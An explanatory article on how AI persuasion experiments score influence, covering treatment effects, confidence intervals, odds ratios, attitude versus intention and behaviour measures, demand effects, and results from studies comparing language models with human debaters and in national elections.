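# Choosing outcome measures in AI persuasion experiments

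## How a persuasion experiment turns a conversation into a score

In an AI persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign people either to have a text conversation with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or not to have one. They instruct the model to argue for a political position, a donation, an investment or some other choice, and afterwards they compare the two groups. Political scientists have long run similar experiments on canvassers and campaign advertisements. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and AI developers now run them on language models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind the manipulation results that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 3 model.

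The persuader is the model or human making the argument, and the persuadee is the participant they argue with. Every experiment also needs an outcome measure, the variable researchers use to score persuasion. It may be a rating on a slider, a signature on a petition, the amount of money a persuadee gives away, or a slider rating repeated ten months later. A claim that a model is "persuasive" means little unless the reader knows which outcome the researchers measured.

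### One experiment from start to finish

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that include most of the steps other researchers use. The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, at about £12 an hour, and excluded anyone who failed a bot or attention check. Participants gave some demographic details, then gave a first rating of their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it, each on a 7-point scale. The petitions were real and covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare.

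Software then randomly assigned each participant to a condition, meaning one version of the treatment. The first experiment had fifteen conditions, one for each combination of five AI models and three kinds of persuasive instruction. The second had eight, each using a different persuasion strategy, with a planned 1,000 people per condition and 2,000 more in the comparison group. Each conversation lasted two to ten turns, where a turn is one message from the persuadee and one reply. The model had a hidden instruction to get the persuadee to sign the petition without revealing that aim. People in the comparison group used the same chat window to have a control conversation about a neutral topic: fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners.

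After the chat, everyone rated the petition and the organisation again, and was then invited to sign. Those who were willing opened a separate page, typed in their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and clicked a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. At the end, the researchers explained the study in a debrief.

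The details vary between experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used both human and AI persuaders and did not tell persuadees whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They averaged three 0–100 ratings to get the attitude score, so that a careless answer to one question would affect it less.

### The treatment effect

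Suppose, with invented numbers, that persuadees' average rating of a policy rises from 50 out of 100 before the conversation to 62 after it, while the average in a control group that chats about recycling rises from 50 to 52. Nobody argued for the policy in the control group, so its 2-point rise must have another source. People may have thought the question over between the two ratings, answered more warmly after a pleasant chat, or guessed what the researchers hoped to see (a demand effect). The persuader therefore gets credit for 62 − 52 = 10 of the 12 points.

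The treatment effect is the average outcome in the persuaded group minus the average outcome in the control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion this way, as the difference between the groups' final ratings. Nobody can observe how the persuaded group would have answered after the control conversation, but because people are assigned to groups at random, the control group's average provides an estimate. The treatment effect is itself an average, so an effect of 10 points may mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

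The meaning of the difference between groups depends on what the control group does. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots affect users' views, shows why a chat makes a better control than no chat. Half of its twelve topics concerned dealings between people and chatbots, and just talking to a chatbot could have changed views on those, so the control group talked to the bot about travel. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group had no conversation and instead turned over cards of written information, which favoured one side, as the model did. In the invented example, if such cards alone had raised ratings from 50 to 57, the measured effect of the same conversation would be 5 points instead of 10. Those 5 points would show how much a conversation adds to slanted reading matter, which is a good but narrower question.

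Chance can also leave the two groups slightly unequal at the start. Say the persuaded group began at 52 and the control group at 50, with final ratings of 62 and 52 as before. The difference in final ratings is still 10, but the difference in how much the groups changed is 10 − 2 = 8. Most researchers use a regression, a statistical model that estimates how strongly first ratings predict final ones and adjusts for the starting difference accordingly. If each extra point at the start predicts 0.8 of a point at the end, the corrected effect is 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 8.4. In the study with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for the policy under discussion, the number of conversations the persuadee had already had, and differences between individual persuaders and persuadees.

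Dropout can bias the results of a randomized experiment. If people who dislike a pushy chatbot leave before the second rating, those who remain will be more agreeable, and the effect will look larger than it is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people left after assignment. Hackenburg and colleagues re-ran their analyses with each missing final rating replaced by that person's first rating, which assumes the conversation had no effect on them. Another check, Lee bounds, removes enough answers from the group with less dropout to equalize the two groups' response rates. The effect is calculated once with that group's highest scores removed and once with its lowest removed, which gives lower and upper bounds.

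### How sure the number is

A different sample of participants would have given a slightly different effect, so researchers report a range around their estimate, usually a 95% confidence interval. The textbook appendix *Fundamental Statistics* explains that if researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. People often misread this as a 95% chance that one particular interval contains the true effect.

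The interval's width depends on how many people took part and how much their ratings vary. If the final ratings have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of 25 points and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/1000 + 25²/1000), or about 1.1 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 7.8 to 12.2. With 100 people in each group, it would run from 3.1 to 16.9, which is too wide to tell a strong persuader from a middling one. Adjusting for first ratings narrows the interval. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment reduces the standard deviation from 25 points to 15, and the interval for the larger study becomes 8.7 to 11.3.

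But the count has to be of people rather than conversations, because persuadees often take part more than once. The comparison of human and AI persuaders on political attitudes used 16,088 conversations with only 4,055 persuadees. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of a standard handbook on medical evidence, warn that ignoring such grouping makes confidence intervals too narrow. The regression above therefore allows for each persuadee's own tendency to answer high or low.

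### Points, standardised units and odds ratios

Two studies can find the same effect and report very different numbers. In the invented example above, final ratings averaged 62 in the persuaded group and 52 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 25 in both. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 68% of the persuaded group and 53% of the control group end above the midpoint of 50.

| Unit | Calculation | Result | Value if there is no effect |
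|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the 0–100 rating | 62 − 52 | 10 | 0 |
| Standardised units | 10 ÷ 25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Percentage points, share of people above 50 | 68 − 53 | 15 | 0 |
| Odds ratio for ending above 50 | (68 ÷ 32) ÷ (53 ÷ 47) | 1.9 | 1 |

Researchers use "percentage points" for both the first and third rows, which can confuse readers, and they give the term another meaning in donation experiments. When persuadees can give away any part of a £1 bonus, an effect of 10 percentage points means that they gave 10p more on average. Everyone may have given an extra 10p, or one person in ten may have given the whole pound.

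A standardised effect is the raw effect divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. This lets researchers compare results from a 7-point scale with results from a 100-point one, but the standard deviation depends on the sample, not the persuader. A 10-point effect is 0.40 standardised units when the standard deviation is 25 and 0.50 when it is 20. A persuader who shifts a like-minded group by 10 points will therefore look stronger than one who shifts a divided group by the same amount.

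Odds ratios, which apply to outcomes with two possibilities, such as signing or not signing, need more care. The odds of an event are the number of people for whom it happened divided by the number for whom it did not, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Cochrane (2022), a network that reviews medical evidence, notes in its training slides that people often misread this figure, and gives an exercise that shows how. If an event happens to 2 people in 10 in one group and 5 in 10 in the other, the first group's chance is 0.4 times the second's, but the odds ratio is 0.25. The same odds ratio can also represent different percentage-point changes, depending on the starting level. An odds ratio of 1.9 raises 53% to 68%, a gain of 15 points, but raises 5% to only 9%.

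*Converting Odds Ratio to Effect Size* (2000) gives a rough conversion in which an effect in standardised units is multiplied by 1.81 to get the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. For the invented result, 0.40 × 1.81 is 0.72, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.1, compared with 1.9 from counting participants directly. The factor comes from fitting a straight line to a curve, so some difference is normal.

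The choice of unit can change which persuader ranks higher. Suppose one study finds that persuader A raises petition signing from 10% to 20%, and another finds that persuader B raises it from 50% to 65%. B has the larger effect in percentage points (15 versus 10), but A has the larger odds ratio (2.25 versus 1.86). Norton, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons*, prove that such reversals can arise whenever analysts compare treatments across separate studies. They cannot arise when A and B share one control group, because both measures then rise with the share of people who sign after talking to the persuader. This is a strong reason to prefer experiments that test many persuaders side by side over rankings assembled from different papers.

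### Five kinds of outcome and one question

The outcome measures in these experiments fall into five kinds.

- Attitude: how strongly persuadees say they agree with a position or support a cause.
- Intention: what persuadees say they will do, or agree to in principle, before it has cost them anything.
- Behaviour: an action that takes money, effort or personal details, such as a donation or a completed petition form.
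- Durability: how much of an effect is left after days, weeks or months.
- Accuracy: how close persuadees' beliefs are to a known correct answer.

Researchers can test durability with any of the other measures by repeating it later. In the study with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to persuadees months later, asked those who had discussed policies the same attitude questions, and gave those who had been asked for donations a new £1 to keep or give away.

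Accuracy is scored by how close the persuadee's answer is to the truth. For attitude, intention and behaviour, a high score means that the persuadee moved where the persuader wanted, whether or not the persuader was right. If the true answer to a question is 30%, and a model arguing for a higher figure moves a persuadee's guess from 40% to 60%, the persuader has gained 20 points, but the persuadee's error has grown from 10 points to 30.

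Persuasion experiments use many outcome measures, so it matters whether they all measure the same thing. Influence may be a single capability that some models and methods have more of than others. Each condition would then have one underlying strength, each outcome would have its own sensitivity, and the treatment effect would be roughly the strength multiplied by the sensitivity, plus chance error. Effects could still differ in size, since getting a signature may be harder than moving an opinion slider, but a condition that scores high on one outcome should score high on the others. Alternatively, there may be several capabilities, and a method that excels at changing opinions may be mediocre at getting people to act. Three invented conditions, each with a treatment effect in percentage points, illustrate the difference between these two possibilities.

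| Condition | Effect on attitude | Effect on signing, if one capability | Effect on signing, if several |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 9 | 8 |

The average effect on signing is 6 points in both of the last two columns, so an experiment that reported only averages could not tell the two possibilities apart. In either case, it would find that AI changes attitudes and increases signatures. To distinguish them, researchers check whether the conditions with larger effects on attitudes also have larger effects on signing, which they summarise as a correlation across conditions. The difference in units matters less here, because multiplying every effect on one outcome by the same number doesn't change the correlation.

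If persuasion is a single capability, the strongest persuaders on the day of the conversation should still be the strongest months later. A strong persuader should also make people's beliefs more accurate when it argues for the correct answer and less accurate when it argues for a wrong one.

If the scores rise and fall together, researchers can use a cheap attitude rating in place of outcomes that are expensive or risky to measure. Otherwise, a ranking of models by attitude change applies only to attitude change, and someone worried about donations, votes or false beliefs would have to measure those directly.

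## Self-reported attitude change

An attitude rating is the easiest outcome measure to collect. A persuadee reads a statement such as "The government should scrap inheritance tax", uses a slider to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, talks to the persuader, and then rates the statement again. Each rating takes seconds, and the method suits almost any topic and detects small changes that a yes-or-no question would miss. In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built an early persuasiveness score for language models from ratings taken before and after people read written arguments, instead of having conversations.

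### From three sliders to one score

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, as in the later study with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three ratings of the same issue. If careless dragging of the slider adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 12 points to every answer, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 12 ÷ √3, or about 7 points. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all three answers share, such as those caused by a persuadee's wish to seem agreeable. If the persuader argues against a statement, researchers have to reverse the scale, so that 30 becomes 70 and a higher score always means more agreement with the persuader.

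The first rating then goes into the regression that estimates the treatment effect. In its simplest form the regression is:

final rating = a + b × first rating + effect × group + error

Here "group" is 1 for people who met the persuader and 0 for the control group. The weight b was 0.8 in the earlier invented example. It is often below 1 because someone who usually feels about 80 but happened to click 90 the first time will tend to answer closer to 80 the next time, even without a persuader.

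Opinions can be very stable over the length of one survey. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with language models, the control group's first and second ratings correlated at 0.94, and the coefficient on the first rating, b, was 1.02. Because b was so close to 1, subtracting the first rating gives nearly the same answer as adjusting for it, and the results stayed largely the same when the researchers analysed change in opinion instead.

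When people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.94, adjusting for the first reduces a standard deviation of 25 points to 25 × √(1 − 0.94²), or about 8.5. Without the first rating, an experiment would need almost nine times as many people for the same precision. The actual gain is somewhat smaller because persuasion moves people by different amounts, which lowers the correlation between their two ratings.

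Asking twice may also change the answers. A paper on *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* lists three worries: the first question may prime people for what follows, make them feel they should stay consistent, or reveal what the researchers are looking for. It also describes the best-known test of these worries, in which Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found that a first rating made estimates more precise without biasing the average effect. However, the persuadees in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* also typed out the reasons for their first rating. If doing so made some of them more stubborn, the measured effects are a little too small.

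### Mean shifts and flips

Two researchers with identical ratings can disagree about which persuader is better if they score the ratings differently. Suppose ten people all start at 46, just on the disagreeing side of the scale. Persuader A moves all ten by 5 points, to 51. Persuader B moves two of them by 25 points, to 71, and doesn't move the other eight. The mean shift is 5 points for both persuaders, but A produces ten belief flips (moves across the midpoint to the side the persuader argued for) and B produces two.

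If everyone starts at 30, A flips no one, because it moves all ten people to 35, which is still disagreement. B flips two people to agreement by moving them to 55.

| All ten persuadees start at | Mean shift, A | Mean shift, B | Flips, A | Flips, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 90 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each persuader uses the same technique in both rows. The flip count depends on how many people start close enough to the midpoint to cross it, so a persuader with a divided but lukewarm audience can get many flips with little influence. The count also treats a move from 49 to 51 the same as a move from 10 to 90, even though the person at 51 could slide back after one conversation with a friend.

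Still, a flip count shows how many people changed sides, which a mean can't. This matters to a referendum campaigner, who would gain more from ten lukewarm converts than from two enthusiastic ones. Someone worried about radicalisation would care more about B, and also about belief strengthening, where people who already agree move further in the same direction. If all ten persuadees started at 60, neither persuader could produce a flip, but A would have strengthened ten people's beliefs and B two.

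Researchers need a control group when they count flips, just as they do when they compare means, because people near the midpoint cross it by chance. Suppose that 12 in 100 participants cross to the persuader's side and 4 cross away from it. Counting only the 12 would overstate the rise in the share of people who agree, which is 8 points. If a control conversation raises that share by 2 points, the treatment effect is 6 points.

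This problem also affects pooled results from different experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers only seven studies, but their outcomes include attitude change, policy support, percent agreement, behavioural intentions, compliance rates and people's own judgements of how effective a message was. How a model compares with others in a pooled analysis may depend partly on which outcome its experimenters chose.

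### Ceilings

The last row of the table shows a ceiling effect. When everyone starts at 90, A can still move all ten people by 5 points. The two people B persuades would have gone up by 25, but the scale stops at 100, so they rise by only 10 each and B's mean shift falls from 5 to 2. A ceiling reduces large shifts the most, which makes strong and weak persuaders look more alike than they are. If everyone started at 95, a persuader that could move people by 20 points would get the same score as one that could move them by only 5.

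Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing topics on which people's ratings have room to move. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues chose policies with moderate public support for the first ten issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. They also reported effects separately for people who disagreed at the start. The average condition moved ratings by 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 points among initial opponents.

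Part of this difference probably comes from the scale itself. Another part may arise because people who already agree with a policy have heard the arguments for it and have less to learn. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the difference. People with very low first ratings tend to give higher second ones, but this also happens among opponents in the control group, and the treatment effect subtracts their change.

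Familiarity with an issue may affect how much AI outperforms human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among persuadees at the 25th percentile of initial ratings but 3.7 points at the 75th percentile, a pattern that a ceiling would produce. The lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. A ceiling may not explain this second difference, because knowing a lot about a policy doesn't by itself put anyone near the top of an agreement scale.

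A single average effect combines audiences with different initial attitudes. The same persuader will get a lower score from a sample full of supporters than from one full of opponents, so readers need to know participants' initial attitudes before comparing two experiments.

### What raised ratings in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*

In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used attitude ratings on a large scale. They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 language models and 707 political issues. They report 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average.

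The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions, and whether it received personal information about the person it was trying to persuade. They could therefore estimate a separate treatment effect for each change, all in the same units.

| Change to the persuader | Extra effect on ratings (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 holds a conversation instead of supplying a 200-word message | 3.6 | 6.9 |
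| A second model picks the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (two Llama models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The instructions tell the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Developers use ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| The model receives information about the persuadee | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The small effect of personal information is surprising, because public worry about AI persuasion has centred on messages tailored to the individual. None of the kinds of tailoring tested in the experiments added more than a point. They ranged from including the persuadee's explanation of their views in the instructions to training models on age, ideology, party and other details.

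Model size affected persuasion less than the last stages of training did. Two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The second model in the table, a reward model, was trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the persuadee's attitude. It added less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

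Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight persuasion strategies, and the instruction to supply facts and evidence did best. It beat a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 2.3 points, while the next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.4. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the other person's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, also did worse. Human canvassers have succeeded with both, so these results apply to the strategies as language models carried them out.

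To estimate what someone could achieve by combining the most persuasive settings, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose settings it predicted would be most persuasive. The model made each prediction without having seen that conversation's outcome, which guards against selecting conversations that did well by chance. These conversations moved ratings by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among initial opponents.

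The systems in these experiments date from May 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how persuasive the best current systems are. The comparisons between methods may remain useful for longer, since all of them use the same scale, similar participants and a control group.

### Debaters, canvassers and AI

A 9-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how far a good human persuader would have shifted attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* makes that comparison. In the first three of its four studies, Hackenburg and colleagues used the same 0–100 scale and ten UK policy positions. The AI persuaders came from several developers and included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all had instructions to rely on information.

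The weakest human group was 132 ordinary Prolific users. A second group of 87 had advanced through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the third study, AI was compared with 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

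| Human persuaders | Their effect on ratings (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The size of AI's lead depends on which AI conversations go into its average. The leads in the first four rows use AI's average across all three studies, while the last row uses its result in the second study, where the coached debaters took part. If the uncoached debaters are compared only with the AI in their own study, its lead over them grows from 4.6 to 6.0 points.

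Coaching did little to make debaters more persuasive. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so they may not have improved at all.

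Group averages might still hide a few people who are as persuasive as AI. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two studies, and the best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points against 13.9 for AI. They adjusted each person's estimate towards the group average, because someone with 20 conversations can easily score well by luck. Without that adjustment, a few people scored above AI, but no more than chance would produce.

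AI lost its lead over debaters when the researchers made its replies about as short and slow as a debater's. In normal conditions, it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. In the second study, one group of persuadees talked to the restricted AI. The difference in persuasion between this AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The restricted AI was also 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI in the same study.

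Given that result, trained debaters evidently aren't at a disadvantage in argument against an AI that writes at their pace. But the restriction changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of instant replies on persuadees from the effect of long ones.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the number of factual claims that AI fits into a conversation. They call this claim density and measure it with software that extracts every statement a fact-checker could look up. "Nurses deserve better" wouldn't count, but "nurses' pay has fallen by 8% since 2010" would, even if it were false. Unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12.

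Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two studies, a line fitted to the logarithm of average claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in the average effect on ratings (R² = 0.89, a correlation of about 0.94). Under this fit, doubling the number of claims should add the same amount of persuasion whether it goes from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40. The relationship was about equally strong within the human conditions and within the AI conditions.

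Three other results support the explanation. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between human and AI persuaders was small enough to be due to chance. When they included the number of claims and the number of words in the same model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern. Slowing the AI down also lowered persuadees' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the chat by only about half as much.

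The R² of 0.89 describes 13 averages, which hide most of the variation between people, so it doesn't mean that the number of claims explains 89% of the differences in attitude change between individual persuadees. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. Conditions with more claims differed in speed, length and often whether the persuader was human.

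The earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, covered many more conditions and found a less tidy pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the persuasion strategy, and strategies that produced more claims also moved ratings further. The correlation was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions, and for 75% among models with a commercial developer's training. The relationship is still strong, but other causes could explain much of the variation.

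It is also unclear why claims would persuade people. Each one may add a little weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. Or people may take the number of points as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of them. The last possibility is the most troubling, because the claims could then persuade without being correct. In the study with human persuaders, counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than counting all claims.

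### Are persuadees telling researchers what they want to hear?

People can report a change in attitude without having changed their minds, and doing so has no consequences for them. A persuadee who has spent ten minutes listening to arguments for a policy, and then sees the same question about that policy again, can easily work out which answer would please the researchers. If some people give that answer without believing it, the treatment effect will include a demand effect as well as persuasion. A control conversation about an unrelated topic, such as recycling, removes only the demand effects that both groups share. It doesn't remove this one, because the control group hasn't been given a similar hint about which answer the researchers want.

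Political scientists faced this objection long before chatbots. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested it by telling some respondents what the researchers hoped to find. They repeated five well-known experimental designs in surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, people read about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally, with or without an emphasis on free speech, and said whether they would allow it. Respondents got no information about the experiment's purpose, a hint, or the full hypothesis.

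Mummolo and Peterson found that the treatment effect was no larger among respondents who knew the hypothesis, which is evidence against the idea that people answer in ways that help researchers. In another version, they gave different respondents opposite predictions about the direction of the result, and this made no detectable difference either. They then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus raised one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. It had no detectable effect in samples from a commercial survey company.

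Those results show that some people can produce the desired answer when it pays, but usually don't bother otherwise. The researchers also considered a pessimistic case in which people able to guess a hypothesis unaided exaggerated their answers to fit it. This would have inflated a typical effect from about 18 points to 21 on a 100-point scale.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, took a similar approach to behaviour, with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger or doing tedious work for pay. They pushed some participants to do more than they normally would and others to do less. The truth without any demand effect should lie between the two groups' results, as long as the push is stronger than whatever hints an ordinary experiment gives.

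Stronger wording produced a much larger gap between the two groups. When the instructions said only that the researchers expected more or less of something, the groups differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. When the instructions told people that they would be doing the researchers "a favor", the gap was about 0.6. On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, those gaps would be about 3 and 15 points. De Quidt and colleagues consider even the weaker wording more explicit than the hints in most studies, and conclude that demand effects are usually modest.

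Much of this reassurance may not carry over to a chat that openly argues for one side. In Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, only about a third of people given no information about the hypothesis could pick it from a list, and many who had read it still couldn't. Sood suggested, in an explanation discussed in the blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), that demand effects were absent only because participants weren't paying attention. Inattention protects chat experiments from demand effects much less, because participants have to read replies and write their own, and the persuader's goal is hard to miss.

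On the other hand, knowing a hypothesis didn't make attentive people comply unless they were paid. A persuader arguing for a policy also isn't quite the same as a researcher asking for a favour, because participants are free to argue back, and disagreeing with a chatbot doesn't obviously let down the researchers. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether a chat works more like the weak push or the strong one. Demand might account for a point or two of a 9-point effect if a chat works like the weak push, but could account for most of it if it works like the strong one.

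*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers some evidence on whether people report attitude change mainly to be helpful. Some participants saw a warning before a model tried to change their views, and in one study a further group also learned the model's specific motives. If ratings rose mainly because people wanted to be helpful, making the model's aim clearer should have raised them further. Instead, ratings were reportedly lower with a warning. But a warning also suggests that the researchers want some resistance, so the lower ratings could themselves be a demand effect.

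Follow-up ratings are harder to attribute to politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a small part of AI's effect remained months later, and they argue that people who were only being polite would have no reason to keep it up that long. This counts against demand as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the much larger immediate effect was politeness, since politeness and real persuasion that fades would both disappear by the follow-up.

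Comparisons between persuaders are more trustworthy than the estimated size of any one effect. The debaters, the canvassers, the fast AI and the slow AI all argued openly for the same positions, and persuadees weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Demand could explain why the slow AI's effect was 4.2 points smaller than the fast AI's only if people were more eager to please researchers after long, quick messages than after short, slow ones. That could happen if a more forceful persuader makes the desired answer more obvious. A direct test would be to tell some persuadees in each condition that the researchers expect the chat to change minds and others that the researchers expect it to fail, then see whether the gap between persuaders changes.

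## Stated intentions and commitments in principle

An attitude rating doesn't show what a person will do. Someone can rate nuclear disarmament at 90 out of 100 and have no intention of signing a petition for it. An intention question is about a specific act, often at a specific time, such as whether someone would sign this petition or whom they would vote for if the election were today. To answer, people have to weigh things they can ignore when rating an attitude. A voter may like a candidate's housing policy more after a chat and still prefer someone else or plan not to vote.

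But saying "I would sign" takes no more effort than dragging a slider, and usually nobody checks whether the person later signs. A participant who wants to please the researchers can do so as easily by stating an intention as by giving a rating.

### Saying, agreeing and signing

A petition experiment can measure success by whether persuadees say they would sign, agree to be taken to the petition page, or complete the form. Here are invented results for 100 people in each group.

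| Step | Persuaded group | Control group | Treatment effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says they would sign | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Agrees to open the petition page | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Completes the form | 18 | 15 | 3 |

All three effects come from the same conversations, and a press release could accurately report any of them as the persuader's influence on "signing".

A persuadee who agrees to open the page, or to donate before entering any card details, has made an in-principle commitment. They have accepted the action but haven't yet completed it or paid any money. Such a commitment is stronger evidence than a hypothetical answer, because the person must next fill in the form or back out, but weaker than a signature, because they can back out by closing the page. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments also include commitment measures, so readers need to check which step a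 reported figure describes.

The effect needn't shrink as steeply as it does in this table. People won over by a strong argument may be more determined than those who would have signed anyway, so more of them may finish. Researchers can find out only by measuring each step as a share of everyone in the group. In the table, the persuader produced three extra signatures, but 51% of the people in the persuaded group who opened the page went on to sign, compared with 60% in the control group. Those percentages make it look as if the persuader put people off, when the rate fell because it also brought in lukewarm people who gave up at the form.

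### Three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) measured both attitudes and stated votes in experiments on three national elections. The first ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024 with 2,306 Americans. Participants rated their preference between the presidential candidates from 0 (strongly Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly Donald Trump), and their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100. They also said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day, with options for a third-party candidate and for not voting.

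Each person then picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate, explained why, and had a three-round conversation with an AI. Software randomly assigned the AI to argue for Harris or Trump. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions again. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, where the AI argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where it argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

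In these three experiments, Lin and colleagues compared people who talked to an AI arguing for one candidate with people who talked to an AI arguing for the other, with no control conversation. This comparison removes any change that comes simply from chatting to an AI, but it adds together two effects in opposite directions, so the result is roughly twice the effect of either AI.

| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference (points) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
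|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for participants who talked to an AI with the standard instructions, about half of the Canadians and a quarter of the Poles. The others talked to an AI with different instructions, such as to avoid facts and evidence.

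In Canada, people who talked to the pro-Carney AI moved 4.6 points towards Carney, and people who talked to the pro-Poilievre AI moved 5.2 points towards Poilievre. In Poland, each AI moved people 5.2 points towards its candidate. These are before-and-after changes without a control group, but they are a better guide to what one campaign's chatbot might achieve than the 10-point gaps between the two groups.

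In a smaller experiment that did have a control group, about 500 people in Massachusetts rated their position on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, from "strongly no" to "strongly yes". This rating falls between an attitude and an intention, because it concerns a real vote but allows any degree of support. Strong opponents assigned to an AI arguing for "yes" ended 14.8 points higher than those assigned to a control AI, though with only 99 people the 95% interval was wide, from 6.0 to 23.7. Among strong supporters, an AI arguing for "no" lowered ratings by 5.6 points. The supporters had most of the scale below them, so lack of room to move can't explain their smaller change.

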